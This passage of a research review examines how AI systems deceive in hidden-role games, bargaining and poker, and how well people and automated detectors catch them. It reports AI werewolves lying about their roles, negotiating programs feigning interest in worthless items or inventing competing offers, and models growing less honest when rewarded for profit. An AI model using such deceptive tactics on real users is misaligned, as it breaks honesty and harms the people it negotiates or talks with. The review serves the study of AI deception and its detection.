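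Win rates also depend on whether villagers can share what they know. In games between AIs, Xu and colleagues stopped several kinds of villager team from talking. The teams won 4% to 6% of their games when silent, compared with 16% to 30% when they could talk, against equally skilled werewolves.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found a more extreme case. They built a Minecraft version of Among Us, in which imposters secretly kill crewmates, who hold meetings to vote out suspects. AI models played both sides. When the researchers limited the imposters to a first-person view, the imposters killed nobody in ten games. Their win rate fell from 40% to 0% with one model and from 40% to 20% with another. Their only win in those games came when time ran out, which counts as a victory for the imposters. The imposters did worse because they could not find their victims, not because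 the crewmates had become better detectives.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Verbal Werewolf* that a team can win because the other side played badly, not because it played well itself. A traitor who beats careless players may not have hidden their role well.

### An AI werewolf among humans

Xu and colleagues tested two AI players built on language models. In the trained player, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sorted the players' statements into probable truths and probable lies and guessed everyone's role. It then proposed three possible statements, votes or night actions, and a smaller network chose one. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for winning. The plain player also guessed the roles but took the single action that the language model proposed.

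Of the study's 160 human participants, 140 played in 20 groups of seven. Each group played 30 games. The trained AI took one person's seat in 10 games, the plain AI did in another 10, and the remaining 10 had no AI. The AI was a werewolf in half of its games, with a human partner and five human opponents.

The players knew which player was the AI. Before the study, they signed a consent form warning them that the game involves deception and that the AI might make dishonest statements to achieve its objectives. They could withdraw at any time.

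The table gives win rates for the player in the seat that varied, each averaged over 100 games. The villagers' side includes the Seer and the Doctor.

| Player in the seat | Won as a werewolf | Won on the villagers' side |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | 54% | 29% |
| Trained AI | 67% | 36% |
| Human | 66% | 38% |

The human results imply that villagers won about 36% of the all-human games and werewolves about 64%. Villagers would have won 8% to 16% if they had voted players out at random, so they seem to have had real success in finding werewolves. Some of that success must have come from the Seer's checks rather than from noticing lies.

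The trained AI did as well as a human werewolf, but the comparison is imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in the humans' favour to 14 in the AI's favour. The trained AI's 13-point advantage over the plain one is also uncertain, with an interval from roughly 0 to 26 points. These intervals assume that the games were independent, but the same 20 groups played all of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

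About half of the training's benefit came from votes and night attacks rather than talking. In games between AIs, the trained program won 70% of the time as a werewolf. Its win rate fell to 66% when the language model alone chose its statements, and to 61% when the language model also chose its votes and victims. A good vote can help a werewolf hide, but killing the Seer early can win the game even for a werewolf whom several people suspect.

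When playing a werewolf, the model had to reason as a werewolf but speak as a villager, and it occasionally revealed its real role. It also contradicted its lies, for example by claiming on the first day to be the Doctor and on the second to have no information from the night. Xu and colleagues report that both mistakes were less common when the model proposed several statements and the trained network chose among them.

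The program's best lies were well timed. In one game, an AI werewolf spoke last, after nobody else had claimed to be the Seer. It claimed to be the Seer and to have identified another player as a werewolf, and nobody could contradict it before the vote.

Villagers won almost as often with the trained AI on their side (36%) as with a human in its place (38%). If players who knew which seat the AI held were voting it out just for being an AI, the villagers should have done worse with it, so there is little sign of this habit. However, a difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed in samples of this size.

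The remaining 20 participants each played with six copies of the trained AI. The participants won 67% of their games as werewolves and 28% on the villagers' side. When a seventh copy took the participant's seat, it won 70% as a werewolf and 30% on the villagers' side. These games are weak evidence of how well people detect AI werewolves, because four of the five players trying to find them were AIs.

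The mixed games could have been a much better test. Whenever the AI was a werewolf, five people faced one AI werewolf and one human werewolf in the same game. If both hid equally well, the villagers should have cast equal numbers of first votes against each. Xu and colleagues report the win rates but not how these votes were split.

### Evil teams with AIs in Avalon

*Secret Robot* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, describes an experiment in which people played a web version of Avalon. Each game was randomly assigned an Evil team of all humans, one human and one AI, or all AIs. Evil teams with AIs did far worse than all-human ones, and mixed teams did worst. The abstract gives no win rates or number of games, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the gap is.

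The mixed team may have done poorly because the human and the AI failed to work together. If the only problem had been that AIs are easy to recognise as Evil, a team of two AIs should have done worse than the mixed team.

Evil partners in Avalon have many opportunities to hinder each other. Suppose both are in a party of three, where a single vote for failure is enough to make the quest fail. If both vote for failure, everyone learns that two of the three members are Evil, because the usual rules reveal the number of failure votes. If each leaves it to the other, the quest succeeds and Good moves closer to winning. Two people may guess each other's intentions better than a person and a program can.

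This is only one possible explanation. A human player's natural chat may also have made the AI partner's messages stand out, or the human may have drawn suspicion by defending a clumsy partner. *Secret Robot* looks for causes in chat logs, votes and timing.

Rahimirad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that AI traitors in Avalon are easier to detect than human ones. Their program GRAIL plays on the Good side and estimates the probability that each other player is Evil. As the game went on, its estimates became confident for AI opponents but stayed less certain for human ones. The researchers conclude that people were better at deception than the language models. However, GRAIL may use different clues from a human player, and the researchers caution that differences between the prompts for Good and Evil AIs make the comparison harder.

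AI traitors' win rates also varied widely. Against teams of four GRAIL players, Evil teams running on OpenAI's o4-mini won 10% of 20 games and those running on DeepSeek-R1 won 30%. Teams using ReCon, a method in which the model reconsiders its plan from the other players' point of view, won 55%. In the human study, pairs of novice human traitors won 33% of 15 games against three GRAIL players and a human. The ReCon teams therefore won more often than the human novices, although the samples were small and the Good teams were not identical.

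### Honest machines on the Good side

In the human study by Rahimirad and colleagues, two humans played the traitors (the Evil team) against a Good team of one human and three AIs. Nobody told the participants that any AIs were playing. Each group played one game with GRAIL as the three AI players and one with AI players running on o4-mini.

GRAIL does most of its reasoning about roles with a statistical model, trained on more than 100,000 online Avalon games, that estimates who is Evil from the parties, votes and quest results. It uses a language model to read the chat and rate only whether a player now seems more suspicious, less suspicious or about the same. The program then adjusts its estimates slightly, and approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

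GRAIL's teams won 10 of 15 games, or 67%, while the o4-mini teams won 4 of 15, or 27%. The difference had a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With so few games, the 95% interval for GRAIL's win rate is wide, from about 42% to 85%.

After each game, participants rated the Good players from 1 to 5 for their contribution to the team and the helpfulness of their comments. They rated GRAIL above o4-mini on both. They also rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of the human Good players, but there was no clear difference in contribution. GRAIL's teams won more often than the o4-mini teams, so some participants may have credited its players for the result rather than for what they wrote.

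The ratings do not show whether people suspected the honest AIs of being traitors. The two Evil players in each game already knew that the AIs were Good, so only the one human on the Good team could have mistaken an honest AI for an Evil player. The best evidence would be how often that person rejected a party of only Good players.

Rahimirad and colleagues scored the votes on parties, and GRAIL's votes were more accurate than the humans' (p = 0.007). But their F-score combines two mistakes, trusting a party with an Evil member and rejecting an honest one, so it doesn't measure false suspicion separately.

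The covert deployment doesn't show that the AIs passed as human either. The researchers acknowledge that GRAIL players on the same team repeated themselves, which made them easy for humans to detect, but don't say how many participants noticed. A player who saw three teammates writing the same way might have concluded that they were machines or wondered whether they were secretly working together.

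### Models in Secret Hitler

Secret Hitler is a hidden-role game in which players elect governments that pass liberal or fascist policies. A five-player game has three liberals, one fascist and Hitler, who sides with the fascist. The fascist team wins by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have passed. The liberals win by passing five liberal policies or killing Hitler.

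Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, tested five openly available models. Each took one seat in a five-player game, with simple bots in the other four. Bauer compared the results with records of games between people on a Secret Hitler website. No human played against the models or judged whether they were lying.

The models won between 24% and 59% of their games as the fascist, compared with 58% for humans. They won between 80% and 97% as Hitler, compared with 55% for humans. The fascist and Hitler win or lose together, so the models' results depended heavily on which role they played and which they left to a bot. Bauer explains that Hitler can do well by acting like an agreeable liberal, which language models do naturally, while the fascist has to deceive more actively.

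Even the 97% is weak evidence of deception, because a model could win without telling the bots a convincing lie. The bots used reputation scores to decide whom to trust, and updated those scores based on players' actions, such as which policies they passed. A language model wrote the bots' chat messages, but the bots did not choose their moves by judging whether someone's story was true.

Bauer measured concealment separately. After each round, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, acted as judge: it read the player's messages and actions and guessed the player's role. The player got 1 point if the guess was "liberal" or "unknown", half a point if the judge confused the fascist with Hitler, and nothing if the guess was right. The Deception Retention Rate is the average of these points. A judge that always answered "unknown" would give every player a perfect score, and this judge often gave that answer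 early in the game.

Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B had the highest win rates in both traitor roles, but they were worse at hiding their roles by this measure. Both write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that private reasoning leaked into the public chat. Their opponents were bots, and a human who read the leaked reasoning might have identified the traitor at once.

Human players approved 53% of proposed governments, while the models approved between 55% and 95%. Games with a model lasted about 8 rounds on average, compared with 12.9 for human games. Bauer attributes much of this to the models' cooperative habits. The human records came mainly from experienced players in seven-player games, so they can't show how a typical group of five people would have fared against the models.

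### Why the results conflict

| Study | Game | The AI's role | Its opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Werewolf | Werewolf with a human partner | Five humans | Trained AI won 67%, a human in the same seat 66% |
| *Secret Robot* | Avalon | Evil, with a human or AI partner | Humans | Far worse than all-human Evil teams |
| Rahimirad and colleagues | Avalon | Good, with two other AIs and a human | Two humans | GRAIL teams won 67%, o4-mini teams 27% |
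| Bauer | Secret Hitler | Fascist or Hitler, with a bot partner | Three bots | Won 24–59% as the fascist and 80–97% as Hitler |

The clearest conflict is between the two studies in which people faced AI traitors. An AI and a human teamed up well in Werewolf but very poorly in Avalon, so a mixed team is not always at a disadvantage.

The rules may explain much of the difference. In the Werewolf games, each player spoke only once a day. If the werewolves kill someone every night and the villagers vote someone out every day, the game lasts at most two days, so an AI werewolf speaks publicly no more than twice. Avalon lasts three to five rounds, with discussion and a quest in each. An Evil player has to explain failed quests and keep a story consistent for longer, which gives the others more chances to catch a mistake.

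The werewolves also needed less skill to coordinate than evil players in Avalon do. One werewolf proposed a victim, and the other saw the proposal before making the final choice. Evil players in Avalon each vote in secret, so they can damage their own side if they misread each other.

Training could explain another part of the gap. The plain AI in the Werewolf study won 54% of its games as a werewolf, 12 points below the human result. An AI relying only on a language model might have done badly in Avalon too. The models also come from different periods. GPT-3.5 was already old by 2026, and Bauer notes that the proprietary models left out of the Secret Hitler tests might deceive better than the open ones. These results are a poor guide to how often people would catch a traitor running on a current model.

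The studies also differed in what players knew. Xu and colleagues' participants knew which player was the AI and played ten games with the same program, so they had time to learn its habits. Participants in the GRAIL study did not know that an AI was playing. Telling people about the AI could help them notice its contradictions, but it could also lead them to excuse them as technical faults. Neither study compared informed and uninformed players, so the effect on role detection is unknown.

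## Bluffing and misleading in bargaining and poker

AI programs have learned to mislead in both bargaining and poker, but the main studies record who did better, not how many bluffs people detected. In a 2017 bargaining experiment, few people seemed to realise that their partner was a program. In 2019, professional poker players lost to a program even though they knew which opponent it was.

### How a bluff changes a price

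A buyer or seller usually has a private reservation price, which is the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest the seller will accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00. Both gain from any price in between, and $1.50 splits the gain equally.

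Suppose the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit but is willing to meet halfway between the two limits. The seller falsely claims that another customer will pay $1.60. If the buyer believes this, the halfway price rises to $1.80. If the buyer doubts it and insists on $1.50, and the seller won't back down, there is no deal. The table also includes an honest seller, who has another customer at $1.60.

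| Seller's claimed limit | Buyer's response | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00, true | Believes it | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $1.60, false | Believes it | $1.80 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| $1.60, false | Doubts it | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| $1.60, true | Believes it | $1.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $1.60, true | Doubts it | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the buyer believes the false claim. The bluff earns 0.80q on average and the truth earns 0.50, so bluffing pays if

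0.80q > 0.50, or q > 0.625

If the seller can still accept $1.50 after a bluff fails, the seller loses nothing by bluffing, so it is always worth trying, at least with a buyer the seller will never meet again.

The hit rate, or recall, is the share of false claims that the buyer doubts, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for true claims. Neither rate can be calculated from the final price. A buyer may recognize the bluff and still pay $1.80, because a gain of 20 cents is better than no deal. Another may believe the claim and walk away, hoping to find a cheaper seller.

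Language models sometimes invent competing offers when they bargain. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, each against a copy of itself. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. o4-mini made up an outside offer 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people in an earlier experiment with the same house.

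Three of the models also made the opposite mistake as sellers, often revealing their limit early, against their instructions. People typically settled on $230,000, halfway between the limits, while two of the models typically settled on $225,000, which left the seller with no gain.

### Facebook's item-trading programs

An early bargaining program learned to mislead people without being designed to. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. The players value the items differently, but the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. Each player sees only their own values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

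The researchers, who worked at Facebook (now Meta), first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They then tried two ways of making it bargain better. One was reinforcement learning, in which the program practised against a fixed copy of the original network and was rewarded based on the points it scored. The other was a planning method called dialogue rollouts, in which the program drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

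Neither method favoured honesty. The people in the training conversations were mostly honest, so a program that only imitated them would seldom mislead. But a program that chooses messages by their expected score will mislead whenever doing so to its simulated partner raises that score.

In one game, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It offered its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else. The human refused, saying the ball wouldn't give them anything. The program then asked for the hats and offered the rest, and the human agreed. The program scored 10 and the human 6.

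Giving up the books looked like a concession, but the program lost no points by it. If each had taken one hat and the human had kept everything else, the human would have had 8 points and the program 5. The program's opening message was an offer, not a false statement, so it wasn't a lie in the traditional sense. The human came closer to lying, because the ball was worth 2 points to them.

The human had little chance of noticing the trick, since someone who really wanted the books could have opened with the same offer. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of feigned interest in worthless items, but they don't report asking the partners whether they noticed.

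The researchers also told the partners that they were talking to other people. According to the paper, few appeared to realise that this was untrue. *Deal or no deal*, a post on Facebook's engineering site, says that most did not. Neither account gives a number or explains how the researchers could tell, so this evidence is about as weak as the lack of accusations in Cicero's covert games.

The partners did react to the programs' stubbornness. The table gives the results against people, with failed talks counted as zero points.

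| Program | Talks ending in a deal | Program's average score | Human's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| With rollouts | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| With both | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

People bargaining with one another reached a deal 80.1% of the time. The program with both improvements tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. It also opened messages with words like "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which its partners found frustrating.

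That program outscored its partners, but it earned less than the one that used rollouts alone because so many people walked away. Against the imitating network, it reached a deal 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points. The network gave in to repeated demands, while people often chose to get nothing instead. Their refusals show that they disliked hard bargaining, but they may not have known that the program was feigning interest in anything.

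Researchers still use this game. The prompt in *IB-RL* (2026) tells a language model to "concede low-value items strategically", which nearly recommends the tactic that the 2017 program learned from its rewards.

### Training newer models for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether rewarding a language model for making a profit makes it less honest. A buyer model and a seller model haggled over groceries such as rice and soap. In each round, both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. In some games, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only the range of its opponent's limit.

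Another model, GPT-5.2, then rated how honest the informed side had been about its own limit, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information) to 4 (complete helpfulness). The five models tested without extra training averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they usually misled the other side without lying outright. In one game, a seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

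Misleading the other side didn't help these models. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gain from a trade, but the informed side got only 28% to 42% of that gain. It tended to move towards the other side's opening price, whatever it claimed about its own limit.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, against an untrained copy of itself. Its reward was its share of the gain, or zero if the talks failed. As a buyer, the trained model lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the two limits, which would be 45 cents in the rice example, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training algorithm, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With the more effective algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

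Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of profit was enough to produce deception, because the reward took no account of what the model said. The drop in honesty scores supports this, but the scores may partly reflect tougher prices. They also trained a single model to play both roles against itself, and its honesty as a seller fell too. In their example, its messages were almost the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only its offers had become more extreme.

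GPT-5.2's ratings are also a poor guide to what a person would notice. The model was given both limits along with the conversation, so it could compare a seller's claim with the truth, while a human buyer would have only the claim. A person might also be harder to exploit than an untrained model, as Facebook's researchers found when people walked away from their toughest program.

None of these three bargaining studies asked people whether an AI negotiator had lied to them, so they give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for human judges. Bargaining would be a convenient setting for measuring both, because the experimenter sets the limits and therefore knows which claims about them are false, whereas nobody could label Cicero's lies with that certainty.

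### Bluffing without words

A poker player can mislead opponents by betting heavily on weak cards. The bet can persuade them that the hand is strong, though it isn't a lie in the traditional sense because the player makes no statement. If all the opponents fold, the bluffer wins the pot, which is the money already bet.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. They point out that a player who bets only with the best possible hand reveals it by betting, so the others will fold. A good player therefore has to make the same bet with some weaker hands.

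A simplified example shows how many. The pot holds $100, and a player makes a final bet of $100. One opponent is left, who must pay $100 to call, meaning to match the bet and see the cards. Calling wins $200 if the bet is a bluff and loses $100 if it isn't. If a share b of such bets are bluffs, the average gain from calling is

200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

This is zero when b is one third. Suppose the player has a strong hand half the time, and bets with every strong hand and half of the weak ones. One bet in three is then a bluff. Seeing the bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 67%, but the opponent gains nothing on average by either calling or folding.

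Pluribus developed its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. During a game, it calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding, balances its play across all of them, and then acts on the hand it has. It also accounts for opponents who start to fold, call or raise more often, which helps it avoid strategies that such a change could exploit.

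Darren Elias, a professional who played against the poker program Pluribus, noticed that it could play identical hands differently, according to Quartz's *Facebook’s poker AI Pluribus can beat humans at Texas Hold ’Em*. In AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019), he says that people try to mix their play in the same way, but that most cannot do it randomly and consistently.

This randomness makes any individual bluff very hard to detect. In the simplified example, even an opponent who knew the player's whole strategy could not tell which of three bets was the bluff. Calling every time would catch all the bluffs (100% recall), but only a third of the calls would be right.

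Estimating how often a player bluffs is a separate task that takes many hands. If an opponent saw the cards behind 50 similar bets and a third were bluffs, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether calling would be profitable. The opponent also misses some evidence, because under the usual rules a player whose bluff makes everyone fold doesn't have to show the cards. Even with a perfect estimate, the opponent would only know whether to call more often in general.

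### What the professionals knew about Pluribus

In the main test, 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns playing against one copy of Pluribus, five at a time. In 10,000 hands played over 12 days, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is one of the compulsory bets that start a hand). Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high rate against such players. The standard error was 2.5, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

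Every player kept the same alias throughout. The professionals didn't know which of their colleagues they were facing, but they could follow each player's habits and tell which one was Pluribus. *AI beats professionals at six-player Texas Hold ’Em poker* (Lu, 2019) quotes Brown as saying his team made "no effort to hide who the bot was". Pluribus made its first moves in a round instantly, while people usually took a few seconds.

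Knowing this, the professionals could try to trick the program. Jason Les, who played about 2,000 hands, told Lu that he and the others tried everything to find a weakness and failed. The program's strategy didn't adapt to its opponents, so anything the players learned about it would have stayed useful. The program's results stayed fairly steady, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that nobody found a weakness.

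These players had no difficulty identifying the machine, but they still lost. It is unclear how well they detected bluffs, because the article reports winnings but not how often players correctly called a bluff.

### Bargaining with people labelled as AI

People may treat an opponent differently if they believe it is a machine, even when it plays exactly like a person. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this without using any AI. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and analysed results from 2,234 people in 776 groups.

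Three players had to divide 12 points, and any two of them could make a deal that left the third with nothing. They bargained by selecting divisions on a grid and could not chat. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value, reaching zero after two minutes. Each group played ten rounds, one of which determined each player's bonus.

People made every move, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players couldn't see their own label. The instructions described the AIs either as independent agents or as agents making decisions for a person. The table shows the results for groups that contained both labels.

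| | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "Human" |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | £0.725 | £0.879 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Average payoff when part of the deal | £0.873 | £0.996 |

Players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from receiving less in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out more often. The bias was already there in the opening offers, where players labelled "Human" who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

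The penalty showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. It was about the same when the supposed AI was acting for a person, although the results don't rule out a small difference.

Because people filled every seat under the same rules, the experiment separates players' reaction to a supposed machine from the effects of anything a real machine might do, but it can't show why they reacted that way. Players may have expected an AI to accept less or cared less about treating it fairly.

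A similar bias may explain some of the Diplomacy players' suspicion of Cicero, but offering an opponent fewer points is different from disbelieving what it says. The players in this experiment could not make false statements to one another.

The only deception participants could detect was the researchers' own, since none of the opponents labeled "AI" were real AIs. At the end, 204 of the 2,227 people who answered (9.2%) said they had doubted those labels. Under the planned mix of groups, about a quarter of participants saw only "Human" labels, so the share among those who saw an "AI" label could be as high as about 12%. The doubters were right, but this doesn't measure how well people identify machines, because the same people might have doubted real AIs too.

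## What live play shows that judging written text does not

In most lie detection studies, people judge finished statements by strangers and do only slightly better than chance. A player in a game can also question the speaker, compare promises with moves and watch the same opponent for hours. Some of these advantages have experimental support, but nobody has measured how much they help people catch an AI player's lies.

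### How well people judge finished statements

In static judging, people rate finished texts or recordings without taking part in the exchange. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, most of whom took no part in the conversation. In a typical study, about 41 people each judged 16 messages, one from each of 16 strangers. Each message lasted about 52 seconds, and half were lies.

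On average, the judges classified 54% of messages correctly, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Average scores for groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, and Bond and DePaulo attributed the occasional high score to chance in small samples. Police officers, court judges and others who meet liars at work had no clear advantage. People did about as well with a transcript as with a sound recording, so reading does not in itself reduce accuracy.

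Diplomacy players receive far fewer lies, so their accuracy can't be compared with that 54%. Bond and DePaulo also give an odds ratio, which does not depend on the share of lies or on how suspicious the judges are in general. It equals the odds that a judge suspects a lie divided by the odds that the judge suspects a truth. A ratio of 1 means the judge can't tell lies from truths. The table also gives this ratio for two groups of Diplomacy players, calculated from the counts of marked messages.

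| Judges | Lies suspected | Truths suspected | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined | 47% | 39% | 1.5 |
| Players in the two human-only test games of Peskov and colleagues | 20% | 5% | 4.4 |
| Players judging other humans in the games with Cicero | 11% | 7% | 1.7 |

The players in the human-only games accused less often than static judges but chose their targets better. They had read earlier messages from the same person and could ask other players about a claim. The lies also differed between the two settings, so live play may not fully explain the difference. The third row includes too few lies to show whether people could detect them.

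### Reading a chat with a disguised machine

Bond and DePaulo's studies all concern human liars. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tested people on text from machines pretending to be human. They used 500 conversations from an earlier Turing test, in which a person questions a "witness" and decides whether it is human or a machine. Half the witnesses were human, and the rest were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or ELIZA, a simple chat program from 1966.

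The researchers then gave the transcripts to 109 students, who each read 50 and made the same decision. This allows a comparison between the person who asked the questions and people who only read the answers.

The original questioners had been right 64.8% of the time, and the students were right 48.6% of the time. The gap was largest for the most convincing GPT-4 witness. Questioners had judged it human in about half of the sampled conversations, but the students did so 78% of the time, more often than they did for the real humans (58%). Few students mistook ELIZA for a human.

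Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups rather than the tasks. The questioners found the test through social media, while the students took part for course credit and had to get through 50 transcripts. However, the students did worse only on the GPT witnesses, and recognised humans and ELIZA about as well as the questioners. A general lack of effort would probably have lowered all their scores.

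This experiment measured how well students could identify machines. They did not have to say which of a witness's statements were false, so their 48.6% is not a lie-detection rate.

### Questioning the speaker

Someone reading a transcript can't ask a follow-up question. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the live test as flexible and adversarial because a questioner who notices a weakness can pursue it. Students playing DoppelBot did this when they asked about the colour of the wall.

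Live questioning can be very effective against a machine. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions for a three-player game as closely as they could, and only one participant misidentified the language model. But the judges who usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human when it played a character could also ask questions, so questioning helps only if some question draws recognizably different answers from the machine and a person.

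The evidence is less encouraging for lies. Bond and DePaulo found 11 studies in which people who talked with the speaker did not differ significantly from observers in telling lies from truths. In five studies that measured trust, those who talked with the speaker believed them more often than observers did.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that people dislike implying that someone they are talking to is a liar. That reluctance should be weaker in Mafia, where accusations are part of the game. Questions are therefore probably more useful to players than to the people in those 11 studies, but no experiment has compared players who are allowed to question an AI suspect with players who are not.

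### Checking words against moves

Before deciding whether to believe a promise in a game, a player can work out some of what would happen on the board if it were false. The lie detector in *Should I Trust You?* automates this reasoning by looking for offers that are too good to be true.

The program first extracts the deal from a message. It translates the message into Abstract Meaning Representation, as the measure of broken commitments does, and lists the orders the sender promises and those the sender wants from the receiver. It then uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

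Let i be the receiver and j the sender. The orders in the offer are âᵢ and âⱼ. The receiver's own plan without the deal is aᵢ, and aⱼ is something else that the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. If u is a player's expected score, the program calculates

Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what the receiver seems to gain by accepting a deal. Switch is what the receiver loses if the sender then breaks it. Edge is what a treacherous sender gains because the receiver accepted.

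Suppose Austria asks Italy to move an army away from their border and promises to support it elsewhere. The table gives invented values for each player's expected share of the final score.

| Italy's orders | Austria's orders | Italy's expected share | Austria's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its own plan | Keeps the promise | 0.20 | not needed |
| Accepts the deal | Keeps the promise | 0.26 | not needed |
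| Accepts the deal | Attacks Italy | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Keeps to its own plan | Attacks Italy | not needed | 0.15 |

Bait is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, Switch is 0.26 − 0.12 = 0.14, and Edge is 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. The offer is attractive, and Austria would profit if Italy fell for it, so Italy has reason to be careful. This doesn't prove that Austria is lying, because a sincere ally may also have a chance to betray Italy.

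A small neural network learns how to combine the three values with the wording of the message, so there is no fixed limit above which an offer counts as deceptive. The researchers trained the network on about 1,800 messages from the human-only games of Peskov and colleagues, then tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies.

For comparison, they gave the messages to Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, along with a description of the board and the orders that Cicero expected the sender to give. In one version, the model classified each message as deceptive or not. In the other, it compared the promised orders with the expected ones and flagged the message if at least half of them disagreed.

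| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the deal and wording | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama, direct judgement | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparison of orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |

When Llama judged the messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them as lies, including 412 that were true. Only 8% of the messages were lies, so random flagging would have had a precision of 8%, and Llama's accusations were hardly more informative than that. It often treated any difference between a promise and Cicero's prediction as a sign of deceit, even though a Diplomacy player usually has several sensible moves.

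The deal detector missed three quarters of the lies, but it raised only one false alarm, so a player could take its warnings seriously. The false alarm was about an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany kept its word, though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia.

The detector missed 61 lies. It had nothing to calculate for 41 of them, such as false claims about what a third player had said, because they contained no deal that it could extract. When the researchers corrected the extracted deals by hand, recall rose only to 30%.

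The comparison doesn't prove that the three values caused the improvement. The detector learned from messages labelled as lies or truths, while the researchers describe giving Llama only instructions. The detector's training and test messages also came from the same twelve games, so it may have learned how particular players wrote. The researchers don't report testing a version trained on the wording alone, which would have shown how much the values added.

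All the lies in this test came from humans. In the sample that mixed messages from humans and Cicero, reviewers agreed with 73% of the deal detector's warnings but only 28% of the warnings from Llama's comparison of orders.

Other evidence also suggests that wording is often a poor guide to deception. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested text-only detectors on arguments that counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe them, whether or not they were factually accurate. Detectors that had worked on other datasets performed close to chance on these arguments. Language models tended to label most of the texts truthful, partly because they treated factual accuracy as a sign of honesty.

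A Diplomacy player can roughly do the detector's calculation by asking what the sender would gain from being believed. After the orders appear, the player can also check whether the sender kept the promise. It's unclear how often players do either, or whether the detector's warnings would help them. The researchers propose to test the detector in live games, where a warning would prompt a player to stop and think.

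### Evidence that builds over turns

Someone judging written text typically sees one short message from each speaker, while players see many and can compare what a speaker says with how they behaved earlier. Players in the disclosed Diplomacy games got better at identifying machines over the turns, though this could be because they guessed "machine" more often. The DoppelBot students also did better on their second day, after learning what to ask.

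Bond and DePaulo provide more direct evidence about lies. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not, so familiarity helped only slightly.

In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, students were less accurate on longer transcripts. The researchers suggest that questioners ended a conversation early when they had a clear answer, so the short transcripts contained the most revealing exchanges. A player who controls the conversation can continue until something revealing turns up, but a reader has only what the questioner got.

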